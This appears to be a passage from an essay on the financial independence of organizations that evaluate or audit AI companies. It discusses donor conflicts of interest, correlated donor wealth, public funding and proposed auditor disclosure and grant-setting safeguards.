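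Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can appoint a majority of the company's board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A funder could require the same of a small committee that decides grants for work on Anthropic. The donor would set the total budget in advance and have no say over individual grants or renewals. The committee's members would still know who provided the money, but they could approve a hostile report without losing anything themselves.

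Having several funders protects a grantee less than their number implies. Epoch AI lists nine donors, but it would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving left, even if the other eight stayed. Donors' fortunes can also be connected. A group that gets a third of its money each from Tallinn, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees could lose much of all three contributions if Anthropic's share price fell. Grantees who want independence should therefore look at where each donor's wealth comes from.

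Public money avoids this problem, and governments already employ model evaluators. But Berger said that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Governments also want their own countries' AI companies to succeed, which is a different conflict of interest. Some public programs rely on the same philanthropists. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the US National Science Foundation runs its $10.9 million AI safety program in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

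Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between the companies and auditing, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate or rate AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, but the recommended rules would also restrict those organizations.

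SFF could adopt a simpler safeguard in its next round. Tallinn could promise beforehand to accept the amounts the Recommenders' curves produce for any applicant that evaluates Anthropic, and SFF could publish those amounts alongside the final ones. He would still choose how much to trust each Recommender, so he should make that choice before seeing who has applied.
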